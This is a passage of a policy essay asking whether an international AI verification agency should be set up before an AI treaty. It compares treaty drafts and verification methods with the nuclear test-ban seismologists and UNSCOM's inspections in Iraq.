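Bilateral treaties rely on the two states' own inspectors in 95% of cases and on an organization's inspectors in 4.9%. Multilateral treaties use an organization's inspectors in 47.4% of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two governments can arrange visits to each other, but hundreds of such arrangements are hard to coordinate. (A treaty with 100 members has 4,950 pairs of states.) A neutral organization's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

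These figures support using neutral inspectors for a treaty with many members, but they don't show that a new body must employ them. The 47.4% seems to include both mechanisms that used new organizations and mechanisms that borrowed inspectors, and more than half of the multilateral mechanisms used neither. The percentages also count mechanisms rather than treaties, so a treaty with many mechanisms affects them more than a treaty with one.

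The case for a new organization rests more on how AI differs from weapons. A chemical inspector can check for sarin, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Chemical inspection rules from 1997 still mostly work, while AI inspectors might have to revise theirs every 6 to 24 months. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want a purpose-built inspectorate and explicitly reject adding AI to the IAEA's work.

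Their organization would resemble the chemical weapons inspectorate, which is used to dealing with private industry. It would constantly track electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, much as the nuclear test ban's organization monitors for explosions from 337 facilities. Inspectors would visit the largest data centers routinely and others when something looked wrong. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because states rarely demand one when the suspect has a powerful ally.

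Staff would be expensive. Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also makes its staff leave after seven years, so it already loses experienced people.

The pay gap makes it harder to found a body early or late. A body founded late, in a hurry, would have to attract engineers away from AI companies within weeks. One founded early would have to keep them for years with nothing to inspect, while paying about a quarter or less of what they could earn elsewhere. Andersson Sundén and colleagues don't say which is worse, because they assume a treaty exists and ask what inspections it would need.

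### The agency in a draft treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, contains the most detailed design for a new body. The treaty would ban the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research that makes AI more capable. Article III creates an International Superintelligence Agency to check compliance with these rules.

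Every member state would have one vote in a conference that meets at least once a year, sets policy and adopts the budget. A 15-seat executive council would supervise the agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, and the conference would elect the other ten for two-year terms. A technical secretariat would do the verification under a director-general whom the council appoints by a two-thirds majority.

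No council member would have a veto, and a simple majority could order a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. If all 15 members voted, eight could send inspectors to an American data center against the US government's wishes. The host country would have to let them in within 24 hours, though it could object to particular inspectors. Members would pay for the agency on a scale derived from the UN's.

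The draft has very little on how to get the agency started. It requires the secretariat to have seven divisions "at its outset", including ones for tracking chips, verifying their use and controlling research, but does not provide for a preparatory commission to hire staff beforehand. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, states must move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities and register it. The agency is supposed to monitor the move on site, and in the same 120 days it would also have to elect a council, appoint a director-general and find inspectors.

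An understaffed agency could also allow training runs by accident. States must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before they begin, and a run can go ahead if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days. The agency can extend that deadline, but it has to send a notice to do so.

If methods are too immature for the agency to be confident that chips are doing only permitted work, the draft requires the operator to power them down and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. Chip factories must also stop making AI chips until the agency can track them. This would work without any new technology, but the less prepared the agency was, the more of the expensive hardware would sit idle. Governments that expected superintelligence to kill everyone might accept that expense, but others would probably want working methods before they signed.

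The draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It doesn't support waiting, either. Its notes point out that the IAEA existed for more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that treaty could give it new tasks. AI has no such body, so the draft treaty has to create one.

A later version included more preparation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) replaced the agency with a technical body under a council whose only initial members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. It also outlined six stages. Governments would start researching verification in the first, test it in the third, and set up the treaty's institutions in the fourth. In the meantime, Scher and colleagues want governments to fund pilot projects, for instance with satellite data, so that some people learn how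 to verify.

### Who thinks it can wait

Hardly anyone argues in print that a verification body can wait. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), by Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, comes closest. It argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown with human inspectors and no new inventions.

Under this plan, called whole-lab inspection, each country would place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the offices and data centers and question staff. They could read the companies' messages, code and records of what the chips were doing, but not change anything. Much of this evidence already exists, because many companies log their experiments and record employees' screens. To find secret projects, the two governments would rely on chip makers' sales records, satellite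 images and data on electricity use.

Choussat and Khoja conclude that only political will is missing. They discuss inspectors from the two countries but not an international organization, so even they don't quite claim that founding one can wait. Making that claim would require combining their argument with several that others have made for different purposes.

### How much political will a treaty needs

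If political will is what's missing, setting up a predecessor body in advance seems hardly worthwhile. States won't use verification methods without political will, however good the methods are, and with enough of it they can found a new body quickly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, imagine a worldwide reaction comparable to America's after the September 11 attacks. If states reacted that strongly, the lack of an existing organization would not delay them for long.

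But a treaty may need less political will if verification is good, as may have been the case with the INF Treaty. Scher and Thiergart think good verification could help bring about an AI agreement, as does the Center for Humane Technology in a podcast on AI treaties.

During the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, for example, Washington was asking for seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The Americans wanted inspections because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. The two sides disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

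Both governments wanted a ban, but not enough to accept the other's number of inspections. Better seismology might have reduced the number Washington needed, but it might also have changed nothing, because Daley stresses that three and seven were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, and that opponents of a treaty can always describe another way to cheat. Daley also thinks verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

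American and Chinese officials could help settle this in the dialogue they set up in September 2026. Each side could ask the other which limits it would accept if cheating were impossible. If the answer is none, verification research won't produce a treaty soon, and Choussat and Khoja are right about what is missing. If officials name a limit but object to the inspections needed to verify it, better verification methods would be very useful.

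### Inspectors in place of new technology

Scher and Thiergart's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, provides the best technical support for waiting. They find that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. For example, inspectors can already count chips and install cameras, though chips that securely reported their own location would be convenient.

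They also propose a way to stop large training runs by making only small changes to existing equipment. Engineers would group chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow one to the outside. Chips in different pods that train a model together must keep exchanging large updates, so the slow connection would make this too inefficient to be practical. Chips that answer customers' questions mostly send text, which would still get through. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to read any code.

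Most of the other methods take longer. The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024.

| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Count chips at declared sites and install cameras | Almost none, if the host allows it |
| Learn to recognize permitted work from power use and network traffic | Under 2 years |
| Add a secure processor and tamper-proof case to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
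| Make new chips with stronger security and wait for them to replace old ones | 2 to 5 years |
| Design chips that can run models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production |
| Build a data center that both sides trust to rerun samples of work | Possibly years of joint work |

These are rough estimates, and Harack and colleagues think a crash program might need only about a year. But if Milton's count of verification engineers is even roughly right, most of the wait probably still lies ahead, two years after Scher and Thiergart made the estimates. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research, and list several on which work must start early. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their report adds that verification will be "far more secure and robust, with less costly tradeoffs" if researchers do the work now.

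The main problem with relying on physical access is the transparency-security tradeoff. Daley notes that someone who checks a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Fear of this makes the inspected state restrict access, so the verifying party is less sure of what it has seen and asks for more access. AI can worsen this tradeoff, because a rival may later use better systems to extract secrets from data that seemed harmless when collected.

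Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies' secrets leak anyway. Employees change jobs and discuss breakthroughs on Slack, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or hack the companies. This argument is fairly persuasive for commercial secrets but less so for military work on the same chips, and a government that can't stop spies may still refuse to give them official access.

Cheaters could also avoid the companies under inspection. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said that large data centers are probably easy to find, since one H100 uses about as much power as an average home and a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Scher was much less sure about finding small sites, and called verifying a research ban a weak point in the plan.

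The two arguments for waiting partly conflict. Inspectors can make up for immature technology only if governments let them see nearly everything, which takes far more political will than a treaty with discreet methods would. If a disaster produces that much will, low-tech verification could work for a while. After a milder shock, governments might want a treaty but still reject the inspections.

A trial could show how well inspectors can detect forbidden training runs through access alone. An AI company could admit inspectors on the terms that Choussat and Khoja describe, while a separate team tried to hide such runs from them. Afterwards the company would list the secrets the inspectors had learned. If the inspectors caught nearly every run and learned little that worried the company, waiting to found a new body would look much safer. A second trial should let the team use another site,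 since a government could cheat somewhere the inspectors weren't watching.

### Money and staff after a crisis

Governments would probably find money for inspectors within days of a serious AI accident. They assembled inspectorates within weeks for Iraq in 1991 and Syria in 2013. Choussat and Khoja expect that mass unemployment, AI-assisted weapons or fear of losing control could make a slowdown popular in both countries at once.

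A treaty might even ease the hiring problem. If it stopped the largest training runs, some of the engineers who work on them would have less to do. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, and an inspectorate might need only a few hundred. Many engineers would still prefer a company's salary, but Britain's AI Security Institute has hired good people for lower pay. The treaty body would have to make sure the engineers it hired didn't inspect their former colleagues.

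Chesterman and Hall object that a government that waits for a crisis has already failed to prevent it. This is the best reason to start early if the first crisis could be irreversible. If the first crisis is a cyberattack or a financial shock, which they also mention, states would still have time to set up inspections before something worse happened.

The agency that Chesterman and Hall propose would not fill the gap, though. It would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and reporting, and help governments regulate. It could start without the United States and China, because Chesterman and Hall don't want those two countries to be able to block the process. But most of the computing power in the largest known clusters is in those two countries, so inspectors who worked only for other countries would get little practice on the sites that matter most.

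International organizations also tend to start slowly. Siegele notes in *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order* that the UN's aviation agency held decades of discussions before it set air-traffic rules, and that the IAEA worked from a hotel in Vienna until 1979. The IAEA example is mildly encouraging, though, because the agency was inspecting nuclear sites long before it left the hotel.

Negotiation takes longer than finding offices, especially when many countries take part. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

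If an AI treaty took that long, its signatories would have plenty of time to recruit inspectors. A predecessor would save the most time if two or three governments signed quickly after a shock. To find out how much time it would save, somebody could ask suitable engineers and former inspectors now whether they would join at a month's notice, and at what salary. A reserve list of several hundred people seriously willing to join would weaken the case for hiring early.

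### Preparing for the wrong treaty

Nobody knows what an AI treaty would limit. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) says that forecasting what governance AI will need is difficult, if not impossible, and warns that early choices about institutions constrain later ones. Cihon and colleagues worry that a central AI body would be brittle. They cite the International Labour Organization, which had great difficulty reforming its membership and rule-making in the 1990s. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* warns the UN against creating an overly broad AI agency without a specific mandate.

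The draft treaty shows how quickly plans can change. In Scher's August 2025 talk, the threshold for monitoring chips was eight H100s. By November it was 16, and the council had shrunk from 15 states to two, so an organization built for the August plan would already have had the wrong governing board.

Technical progress can make inspectors' training obsolete too. According to Scher and Thiergart, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. An inspectorate that had learned to find large clusters would have to look for much smaller ones. Daley adds that models can gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without a new training run.

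But a body founded later would face the same problem in its second year. Any treaty worth having should last longer than one generation of AI models, so the inspectors will have to keep learning no matter when they start. Cihon and colleagues suggest ways to make institutions more flexible, such as regular renegotiation and sunset clauses, which close a body on a fixed date unless its members renew it.

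Some skills would also be useful under very different treaties. The draft treaty caps training and bans some research. Choussat and Khoja would limit post-training, the further training that turns a basic model into a useful one, as well as AI's role in designing its successors. Daley considers a deal with no cap, under which the United States and China would only declare large training runs in advance. All three need someone to count chips and look for undeclared ones. Only the draft treaty needs officials to decide which research is forbidden, and only Choussat and Khoja's plan depends on inspectors reading a company's internal messages.

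Researchers could extend this comparison to a dozen possible treaties in a few weeks. If most of the work were common to nearly all of them, governments could start on it without knowing which treaty was coming. I suspect that nearly all of the treaties would involve chip counting, but not rules about particular training methods.

### A weak body in the way

An early institution could also do harm if it is weak. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective central body that survives "may become a blockade against better efforts", because governments can point to it whenever someone proposes a stronger one. If it fails in public, it may discredit the whole idea of such a body. It also gives lobbyists a single institution to target.

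A body founded before the great powers want limits would probably be weak, because its founders could persuade them to join only by asking very little of them. Cihon and colleagues describe the Paris Agreement on climate change as an example. Negotiators kept its legal obligations light so that the American president could join without the Senate, and the United States later left anyway. An AI body with similarly light obligations might publish reassuring reports about companies that volunteered information while the most important training runs took place elsewhere.

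The IAEA's history is the best answer to this worry. The agency began work before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its existence didn't stop states from agreeing on the treaty or from giving the agency much more to do. But one success doesn't show that weak bodies usually grow stronger. Historians could compare the IAEA with other institutions that started before states had agreed on strict rules, and count how many gained powers, stagnated or delayed a replacement.

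The risk also depends on what the early body does. If it certifies that countries or companies are behaving well, people may believe it when they shouldn't. A laboratory that tests seals and tries to defeat monitoring equipment doesn't certify anyone's behavior, and it reduces false confidence when it reports that a seal or device has failed. It could still absorb money and attention, so a sunset clause would be sensible for it too.

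### Whether AI could do the preparation

Perhaps the technical work will soon take much less time. If AI systems can design secure hardware and search it for flaws, a project that would have taken engineers three years might take a few months, and governments that start later would get the same result for less money. AI could also help with inspections. Choussat and Khoja propose having AI agents read a company's records and flag anything suspicious for human inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine secret material and reveal only whether it complied with the rules.

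Some of the work won't speed up as much. Factories have to make the new equipment, and technicians have to install it in data centers around the world. Scher and Thiergart expect that new chips would need more than a year to make up most of the world's computing power, however quickly someone designed them. Each side would also need time to examine any monitoring device designed by the other side's AI.

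Daley points out that AI improves evasion as well as monitoring, and more efficient training methods could let a developer gain dangerous abilities while staying under the treaty's limit. AI that can do years of verification research in months can probably speed up AI research too, so the treaty may become urgent just as the tools for verifying compliance become easy to develop. Waiting until then would leave very little time to manufacture and install them.

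A government could measure the speedup with one of the devices in Scher and Thiergart's list, such as the secure processor for existing chips. A small team would use the best AI systems available to build a prototype, and a rival team would use the same systems to try to defeat it. If the rival team had not defeated a design after a few months, governments could reasonably postpone more of the research. They would still need to measure how long it takes to equip a whole data center.

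## The seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban, 1976 to 1996

In 1976 a group of seismologists, the Group of Scientific Experts, began designing a monitoring system for a treaty that governments did not start negotiating until 1994. The group is the clearest case of verification expertise built before a treaty. When governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, much of the treaty's main seismic network was already running. But the group probably saved the negotiators less time than this suggests, and it had some advantages that an AI group would lack.

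### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Underground tests, which the 1963 treaty had left legal, were the hardest to detect. A test in the air spreads radioactive debris, but a bomb buried deep enough may leave nothing to detect from far away except the shaking of the ground. Earthquakes, which are far more common than nuclear tests, also shake the ground.

Seismologists look for several differences between earthquakes and explosions. An event that starts 50 kilometers down can't be a bomb, because nobody can bury one that deep. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually sends stronger slow waves along the surface. These signs are harder to read in weak events. In 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva and discussed a network of about 170 land stations. According to *The GSE Story* (Console 2025), the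 network would have identified 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. The Soviets estimated that the other 10% would amount to 20 suspicious events a year, while the Americans estimated 100. The 1963 argument over the number of inspections grew partly out of this uncertainty.

A cheating state could also muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large cavern, or hide it behind an earthquake. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, describes two Soviet explosions that show what good instruments could and couldn't do. NORSAR is a Norwegian institute that the United States funded to record Soviet tests. It used arrays, groups of sensors whose combined signals stand out better from background noise. On 14 September 1979 it recorded a large earthquake in Kamchatka and, a minute later, a Soviet test of less than one kiloton, which showed up clearly once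 seismologists filtered out the lower frequencies. Two days later Soviet engineers set off a third of a kiloton beside a Ukrainian coal mine. NORSAR's computer detected it, but an analyst thought the signal too poor to put in the bulletin. Apparently nobody abroad knew about the explosion until a Russian newspaper reported it in 1992.

### A group with a narrow job

Seismologists had met occasionally in Geneva since 1958. After a meeting in July 1973, two Swedish defense researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that such meetings would never produce a monitoring system. Sweden proposed a standing group. The Geneva disarmament conference, where East, West and non-aligned states discussed arms control, set one up on 22 July 1976. The group was to describe a worldwide network of seismic stations, the communications between them, and the centers that would process their data. In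 the first year or so, people from 27 countries took part, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India, Pakistan, and East and West Germany. Chinese scientists had joined by 1986.

The group could not negotiate a ban or decide whether anyone had broken one. According to *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (Dahlman, 2013), governments also confined it to seismology for political reasons. Governments could take part without committing to a treaty, or even to talks about one. The group met for only four weeks a year, but hundreds of people worked on its projects in their own countries. It had two chairmen in 20 years, both Swedish, and Dahlman was the second.

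In *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group*, Basham (1977) gave Canadian officials a confidential account of how the rivals worked together. The Soviet delegate insisted on more than one international data center, including one in the Soviet Union. Several delegates replied that one was enough scientifically, and the Dutch delegate said that a second would be a political requirement and not a matter for the group. After four drafts, the group accepted the Soviet demand but gave a technical reason for it, proposing more than one center "to achieve a reliability acceptable to all".

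The group postponed other disagreements. Norway wanted to start planning a test at once and have results by the end of 1978, but the Soviet Union proposed holding one only after a treaty had entered into force. Sweden cut a passage on why explosions of the same size looked different at the American and Soviet test sites, apparently to avoid controversy while Washington, London and Moscow were holding their own talks on a ban. The group did not formally discuss how states would use the data to accuse each other, which was outside its mandate. Basham expected the group's report to contain nothing striking for seismologists. He was tempted to say that the visible agreement among two dozen seismologists from rival camps mattered most.

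The report came out in March 1978, less than two years after the group's first meeting. It proposed a network of more than 50 stations. Each would routinely send a short summary of every signal, including its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording only on request.

### Three worldwide tests

The group ran many small trials and three large tests. The figures in the table come from Ringdal and colleagues, two of whom worked in the group.

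| | 1984 test | 1991 test | 1995 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15 October to 14 December | 22 April to 9 June | Began in January 1995 and was still running when the treaty was signed |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary |
| Data exchanged | Short summaries | Summaries and parts of full recordings | Full recordings, sent continuously by primary stations and on request by auxiliary ones |
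| Data centers | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | The same three and Canberra | Arlington only |

In a 1984 test, the stations sent their summaries over the network that weather services use. The group gained useful experience but found that it needed better equipment and common standards. The Soviet Union and its allies had been cautious about exchanging full recordings, although analysts could have learned much more from them. But in July 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, the Soviet ambassador in Geneva spoke in favor of using them. Soviet experts also began attending workshops outside Geneva, which they had not done for years. By 1989 the group had redesigned the system to use better computers and communications.

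In the 1991 test, four centers analyzed the data and took turns merging their lists of events into one. The participants concluded that the real system should have a single center, as several delegates had argued 14 years earlier.

They also needed better software to work out which signals came from the same event when dozens of stations each reported many signals a day. The old method was to guess a location and then search for signals that fitted it. NORSAR had developed a method that covered the map with a grid and continuously checked, for every point, whether the signals arriving at different stations could have come from there. An American contractor extended it to the whole world for the 1995 test.

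That test was close to a full rehearsal. About 50 people worked full time at the Arlington center, and the United States paid its costs of around $30 million a year. After a year and a half, the group reported in the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) that a single center could do the job and that it had solved the main technical problems, with a few exceptions. Coverage was very uneven, because North America, Europe and Australia had more auxiliary stations than the system needed. Estimates of an event's depth, which can rule out a bomb, still needed work.

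The group also recommended evaluating and installing procedures for proving that the data were genuine. Surprisingly, this had still not been done after 20 years, even though a cheating state might well send false data. But the tests used volunteers and mostly natural earthquakes. They showed that countries could run the system together if they wanted it to work, but provided much less evidence about how it would perform with an uncooperative country.

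### What the treaty took over

In December 1993 the conference decided that the coming negotiations should take the group's work into account. The following March the group gave the negotiators its plan for the 1995 test in the UN's *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994). The treaty's seismic network closely follows that plan, with 50 primary stations that report continuously and 120 auxiliary ones that send data on request. By August 1996, 32 of the primary stations and 38 of the auxiliary ones were taking part in the test. On 1 October, a week after the signing, operators around the world made coordinated changes to bring the test network into line with the treaty's, according to Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug (1996).

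The negotiators also adopted the idea of a single data center, and the one in Arlington served as the prototype. The group had written about 1,000 pages of documentation, much of it suitable for the new system's manuals. Many of its members sat on the expert group that designed the treaty's monitoring system, and some later worked for the treaty's organization in Vienna. Dahlman became the first chairman of the organization's working group on verification.

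Under the treaty, the data center lists and describes events but, like the group before it, does not judge whether an event was a bomb. The member states decide that. An on-site inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 states on the executive council. The group had prepared neither rule, so the diplomats had to negotiate both.

### How much time it saved

Seismology can be roughly compared with the treaty's three other methods, on which countries had shared little experience: detecting radioactive particles and gases, low-frequency sound in the air, and sound in the oceans. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary throughout, judged seismology the most developed of the four and gave the group much of the credit. The experts first had to agree on what the other three could achieve, but they still settled on 80 stations for radioactivity, 60 for sound in the air and 11 for sound in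 the oceans in time for the same treaty.

So negotiators can agree on a network in about two years without two decades of preparation. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the seismologists, because their data center and network served as a model for the other methods, and their own method had the hardest job. Lack of preparation also seems to have influenced what the treaty left out. The negotiators considered satellites and sensors to detect the flash and electromagnetic pulse of an explosion, but few countries knew much about them, and a dedicated satellite system would have been extremely expensive.

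Preparation sped up some decisions. In late 1995 the negotiators asked the group for enough material for the negotiators' experts to settle the list of auxiliary stations in the following two weeks (Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer, 1995). The group proposed 128, and the experts soon agreed on 119. China then asked for an extra ocean-sound station north of Norway, but Russia refused. The Norwegians suggested a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen that could also pick up sound waves from the sea, and everyone agreed.

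In January 1996 Russia objected that the network monitored Russia's Arctic test site more closely than the American one in Nevada. The experts added an array 250 kilometers from the Nevada site, strengthened a station near China's, and downgraded two others to keep the total at 50. Because they had worked together for years, they could find such compromises quickly, though they could not prevent the disputes.

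The group probably saved several years in getting a working seismic system, but perhaps only months in negotiating the treaty. Even with its experience, it needed three and a half years to get from the end of the 1991 test to the start of the 1995 one. Newcomers starting in 1994 would surely have needed longer, so governments might have signed the same treaty with most of its seismic system unbuilt.

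### Why the wait lasted until 1994

Most of the delay was political. The basic design was ready in 1978, but negotiations had to wait for the end of the Cold War and for pauses in nuclear testing by the Soviet Union in 1990 and by the United States and Britain in 1992. Governments began negotiating a year before the 1995 test of the full system started, so they were not waiting for proof that it worked.

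The technology of 1978 was much weaker, though. Console recalls telex links that carried about 80 bits a second, far too slow to exchange full recordings routinely. The United States still thought verification would be inadequate without some on-site inspections. It is hard to know whether a friendlier American government would have accepted the 1978 system.

Technical doubts also made the politics worse. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and for years many Americans suspected the Soviet Union of breaking it. This was partly because the old, stable rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits waves better than the rock under Nevada, so Soviet explosions looked bigger than they were. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and NORSAR's estimate for the Soviet one, based on a different type of wave, was consistent with the limit. Ringdal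 and colleagues report that the controversy then disappeared. Sweden had cut this subject from the group's report in 1977, which avoided conflict in Geneva but left a misunderstanding that scientists might have cleared up sooner. However, American instruments were not allowed onto the Soviet site until Gorbachev agreed to it.

The CTBTO, the treaty's organization, credits the group with keeping the idea of a ban alive when governments lacked the will for one. This claim is plausible but hard to test, and the CTBTO may not be impartial because it inherited the group's work.

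In August 1996 India and Iran opposed the treaty's final text in Geneva, where every state had to agree. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. Seventy-one states signed it on 24 September. But the treaty could not enter into force until 44 listed countries had ratified it, including India, whose objections were political and would not be resolved by better seismology.

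### What an AI group could copy

The seismologists' arrangement with governments is the easiest part to copy. Governments could appoint experts for many years and give them a narrow technical task without committing to a treaty. The UN's AI panel can't run experiments, and China isn't in the network of AI safety institutes, but the United States and China could add a group that runs experiments to their new dialogue on AI.

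Such a group could also use the seismologists' two levels of data. A data center might routinely report a short summary, such as its electricity use and the number of chips running, and release detailed records only when something looked odd. This would expose less than constant access, though the detailed records would still be sensitive.

The analogy with AI is weakest in how evidence is collected and how much it reveals. Seismic waves cross borders, so Norway could record tests in Kazakhstan, 4,000 kilometers away, without Soviet permission. Outsiders have no comparable way to see what a data center's chips are computing. Seismic recordings also reveal little about how a bomb works, yet the Soviet Union took ten years to become comfortable exchanging full recordings. Records of an AI company's computations would reveal much more.

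Seismologists could also practice on earthquakes, which happened every day, belonged to nobody and interested scientists who had no connection with arms control. The closest equivalent in AI is the ordinary work of data centers, which is just as plentiful but private. A group could instead use university computers and published models, with Chinese and American engineers trying to hide training runs from each other. The group should let participants send false data from the beginning, which the seismologists did not do.

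The seismologists studied rock, which doesn't change to avoid detection, and what they learned about it in 1976 was still true in 1996. AI developers frequently change their training methods, so an AI group would have to repeat its tests much more often than every four to seven years.

A group preparing for AI verification would not necessarily need 20 years. The seismologists produced their basic design in less than two years, then waited six more for a worldwide test that Norway had wanted almost at once. They met for four weeks a year, or about 80 weeks over the 20 years. A full-time group could meet for that long in under two years, but it would still have to build equipment and persuade the owners of data centers to let it in.

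## Inspectorates set up within weeks: Iraq in 1991 and Syria in 2013

The seismologists worked for 20 years before governments signed the treaty they had prepared for. By contrast, UN inspectors began checking Iraq's chemical weapons ten weeks after the Security Council ordered it in 1991, and an inspection team reached Syria in four days in 2013. These cases are fair evidence for waiting for an AI treaty before founding a verification body, but the inspectors had learned about chemical weapons years earlier, and neither government was in a good position to turn them away.

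### Ten weeks to Iraq

On 3 April 1991, about five weeks after the Gulf War ended, the Security Council adopted resolution 687. It required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometers. Iraq had 15 days to declare these weapons, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. The Council gave the nuclear work to the head of the IAEA and the rest to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM).

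The resolution bound Iraq as a UN member and set the terms of the cease-fire. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, said in an interview for the *Yale-UN Oral History* that he believed a serious breach would end the cease-fire and make a new attack on Iraq legal (Ekéus and Krasno, 1998). The Council also banned Iraqi oil exports until it agreed that the weapons were gone, and Ekéus often reminded Iraqi officials of the ban.

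A few UN disarmament officials opened UNSCOM's first office in April. In its first months the headquarters had no more than a dozen officers and experts, according to the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) by UNMOVIC, the body that later replaced UNSCOM. The staff drafted an agreement on inspectors' rights, which Iraq accepted on 14 May. It allowed inspectors to go anywhere without notice, copy records, interview people and take samples out of the country.

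The table shows when inspections began in each field and what experience the inspectors could draw on.

| Field | First inspection | Days after the resolution | Earlier experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 15 May | 42 | The IAEA already inspected nuclear sites, including Iraq's |
| Chemical | 9 June | 67 | Years of treaty talks, defense laboratories and mock inspections |
| Missiles | 30 June | 88 | Some inspections between states, but no international system |
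| Biological | By 2 August | At most 121 | A treaty with no inspections, and very few experts |

Inspections started sooner in the fields where people had more practice. The comparison is rough, because Iraq had declared that it had no biological weapons, and UNSCOM gave priority to the chemical weapons and missiles it knew existed.

### Borrowed experts, helicopters and laboratories

No international system for inspecting chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles existed in 1991. But governments had been negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva for years, and Ekéus had twice chaired the talks. Ekéus and Krasno record that he knew the "small club" of laboratory scientists who advised the delegations and picked many of his inspectors from it.

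UNSCOM also borrowed methods from earlier UN investigations of chemical attacks during the Iran-Iraq war, from IAEA procedures for visiting sites, and from mock inspections that several governments had staged to prepare for the convention. Britain's mock inspections, which Milton wants to imitate for AI, had ended only the year before.

Governments lent UNSCOM most of its equipment and usually paid its experts' salaries. Germany provided three large helicopters, and the United States flew U-2 surveillance planes over Iraq. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, Finland, Norway and Sweden analyzed samples. UNSCOM assembled its teams in Bahrain, where they had a few days to prepare before flying to Baghdad in a borrowed transport plane.

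Experts were harder to find in the other fields. Six or seven countries supplied nearly all the biologists. The missile specialists came from the United States, Britain, France, Russia and Germany, where the former East German army had owned the same Scud missiles as Iraq. China declined to send missile experts. Ekéus thought this was because specialists who work together every day keep their national secrets for a month or two, then start telling each other how they did things at home.

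UNSCOM had no regular budget. It relied on donations and frozen Iraqi assets, and in October 1996 it warned that it would have to start shutting down in January unless Iraqi oil money arrived. An inspectorate can evidently start without secure funding, but its chairman then has to spend a lot of time asking governments for money.

### What the early inspectors missed

The first teams were good at checking what Iraq had declared. In October 1991 inspectors began a month-long visit to Al Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons site, and made a detailed inventory that largely matched the declaration. They also found traces of research on nerve agents that Iraq had not mentioned (Ekéus, 1991, *Letter dated 4 December 1991 from the Executive Chairman*). Ekéus also reported that Iraq cooperated at declared sites but obstructed inspectors at sites UNSCOM had chosen.

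Ekéus wrote that nothing so far clearly contradicted Iraq's declaration on missiles. Three months later Iraq admitted it had hidden about 90 missiles and more than 24,000 chemical munitions. It said it had secretly destroyed most of them the previous summer, while inspectors were in the country. Altogether, Iraq had kept back two thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

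Biological weapons took the longest to uncover. In August 1991 Iraq admitted only to defensive research. It acknowledged an offensive program in July 1995, after UNSCOM had collected strong evidence. It admitted putting germs and toxins into weapons only after the head of its arms industry defected the next month. The program was hard to uncover partly because the same equipment has peaceful uses. Iraq had produced biological agents at a plant built to make foot-and-mouth vaccine.

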